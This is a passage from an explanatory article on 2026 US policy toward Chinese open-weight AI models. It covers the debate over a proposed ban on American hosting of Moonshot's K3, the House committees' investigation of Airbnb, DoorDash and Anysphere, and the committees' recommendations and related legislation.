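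The letter opposes a broader proposal than McGuire's. He would exempt American open models and said that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open weights as such. His plan would help American developers of open models by removing their cheapest competitors. The signatories' better argument against him is that those competitors' models are currently stronger. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A business that lost access to K3 would have to accept a weaker open model or pay more for a closed one.

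Chinese commentators also emphasised cost. In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), industry experts called the congressional inquiry politically driven and predicted it would make AI more expensive for American companies and consumers. The newspaper had an interest in saying so, but DoorDash and Airbnb did choose the models partly to save money.

Another reply is that a ban on American hosting would send customers to hosts with fewer controls. This would be a serious flaw in a rule that covered only cloud providers, because a company that could no longer buy K3 from Amazon might turn to Moonshot's own API, where Moonshot can read the prompts. McGuire's first measure would stop American businesses from using that API. His third is meant to deal with hosts abroad, but the US government would have to find out which models run on American chips in other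 countries, and a host can easily rename a model.

Defenders can also point out that the weights are already public. The United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. A rule for cloud providers would avoid this problem by regulating the hosting service instead of the weights. Few businesses can run a model of K3's size themselves, so cutting off the large American hosts would remove a good part of its market. The same rule would affect a small model that runs on a laptop much less.

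The arguments for a complete ban depend heavily on hidden faults and money, because a managed API on an American cloud carries less risk to data and less risk of misuse than the other ways of getting K3. Lawmakers could reduce those risks further by requiring hosts to test the model, monitor for abuse and withhold customer data from Moonshot.

### The House investigation

Congress had begun to examine Chinese models well before the talks. On 29 April 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) lists Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax among the developers that concerned them.

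The chairmen extended the inquiry to DoorDash on 31 July, four days after Moonshot published K3's weights. The House Select Committee on China announced their letter in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In the letter, the chairmen conceded that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise. They asked for documents and briefings, and all three companies provided them.

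The two committees released their findings on 20 November, two months after Amazon had announced K3 on Bedrock. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), claimed in its title that China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The examples are more ordinary:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
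- DoorDash engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the base.

Bot Mutiny reviewed roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, in which the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. They called the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". They also described Chinese military tenders, including one from July that required a cyber training centre to use DeepSeek, and noted that major American companies used some of the same model families. Anyone can download the model files, so using the same family does not connect DoorDash to the Chinese army.

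Moonshot thus appears as the supplier of a base model. All three case studies are about companies that use Chinese models, and none of the headings for the five findings or the recommendations mentions the cloud companies or Moonshot's deals with them. According to one heading, though, "the monetization phase has begun" for Chinese open models. That description and the chairmen's remark about new licences both fit Moonshot's demand for a revenue share.

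The chairmen made 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They want a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow procedure for waivers. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

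These proposals are much narrower than McGuire's. A contractor could not use K3 to write software for a federal agency, even through Bedrock, and a power company could not let it control the grid. Amazon would have to withhold K3 from some of its most valuable customers, but it could still pay Moonshot and sell the model to most businesses, such as a shoe chain that uses it for customer emails. The bill of materials would have mattered most in a case like Composer 2, where Cursor's customers could have learned from it that they were using a Kimi model.

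Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. Airbnb's decision to run its models on American servers suggests that it is more careful than that, but the decision addresses only the risk to data.

### What was binding by early December

The chairmen's recommendations do not bind anyone until Congress or an agency acts on them. The September advisory was a warning, and the government's test results for K3 did not require a host to add safeguards or stop selling the model.

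The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House by May, would let the government restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips through the cloud, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. The bill could affect Moonshot when it rents chips to train its models, but it would not in itself stop Amazon from running K3 on Amazon's own chips for an American business. Hess still described cloud access as a loophole on 6 November, so the restriction had not taken effect by then.

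McGuire predicted in July that within a year the United States would ban Chinese models or forbid American clouds from serving them. No such rule seems to have been in force during the autumn, because all three clouds kept adding Chinese models to their catalogues. Moonshot was also not under sanctions in early December. Export controls still limited which chips and software American companies could send it, but the only permission a large American host is known to have needed to sell K3 was Moonshot's own.
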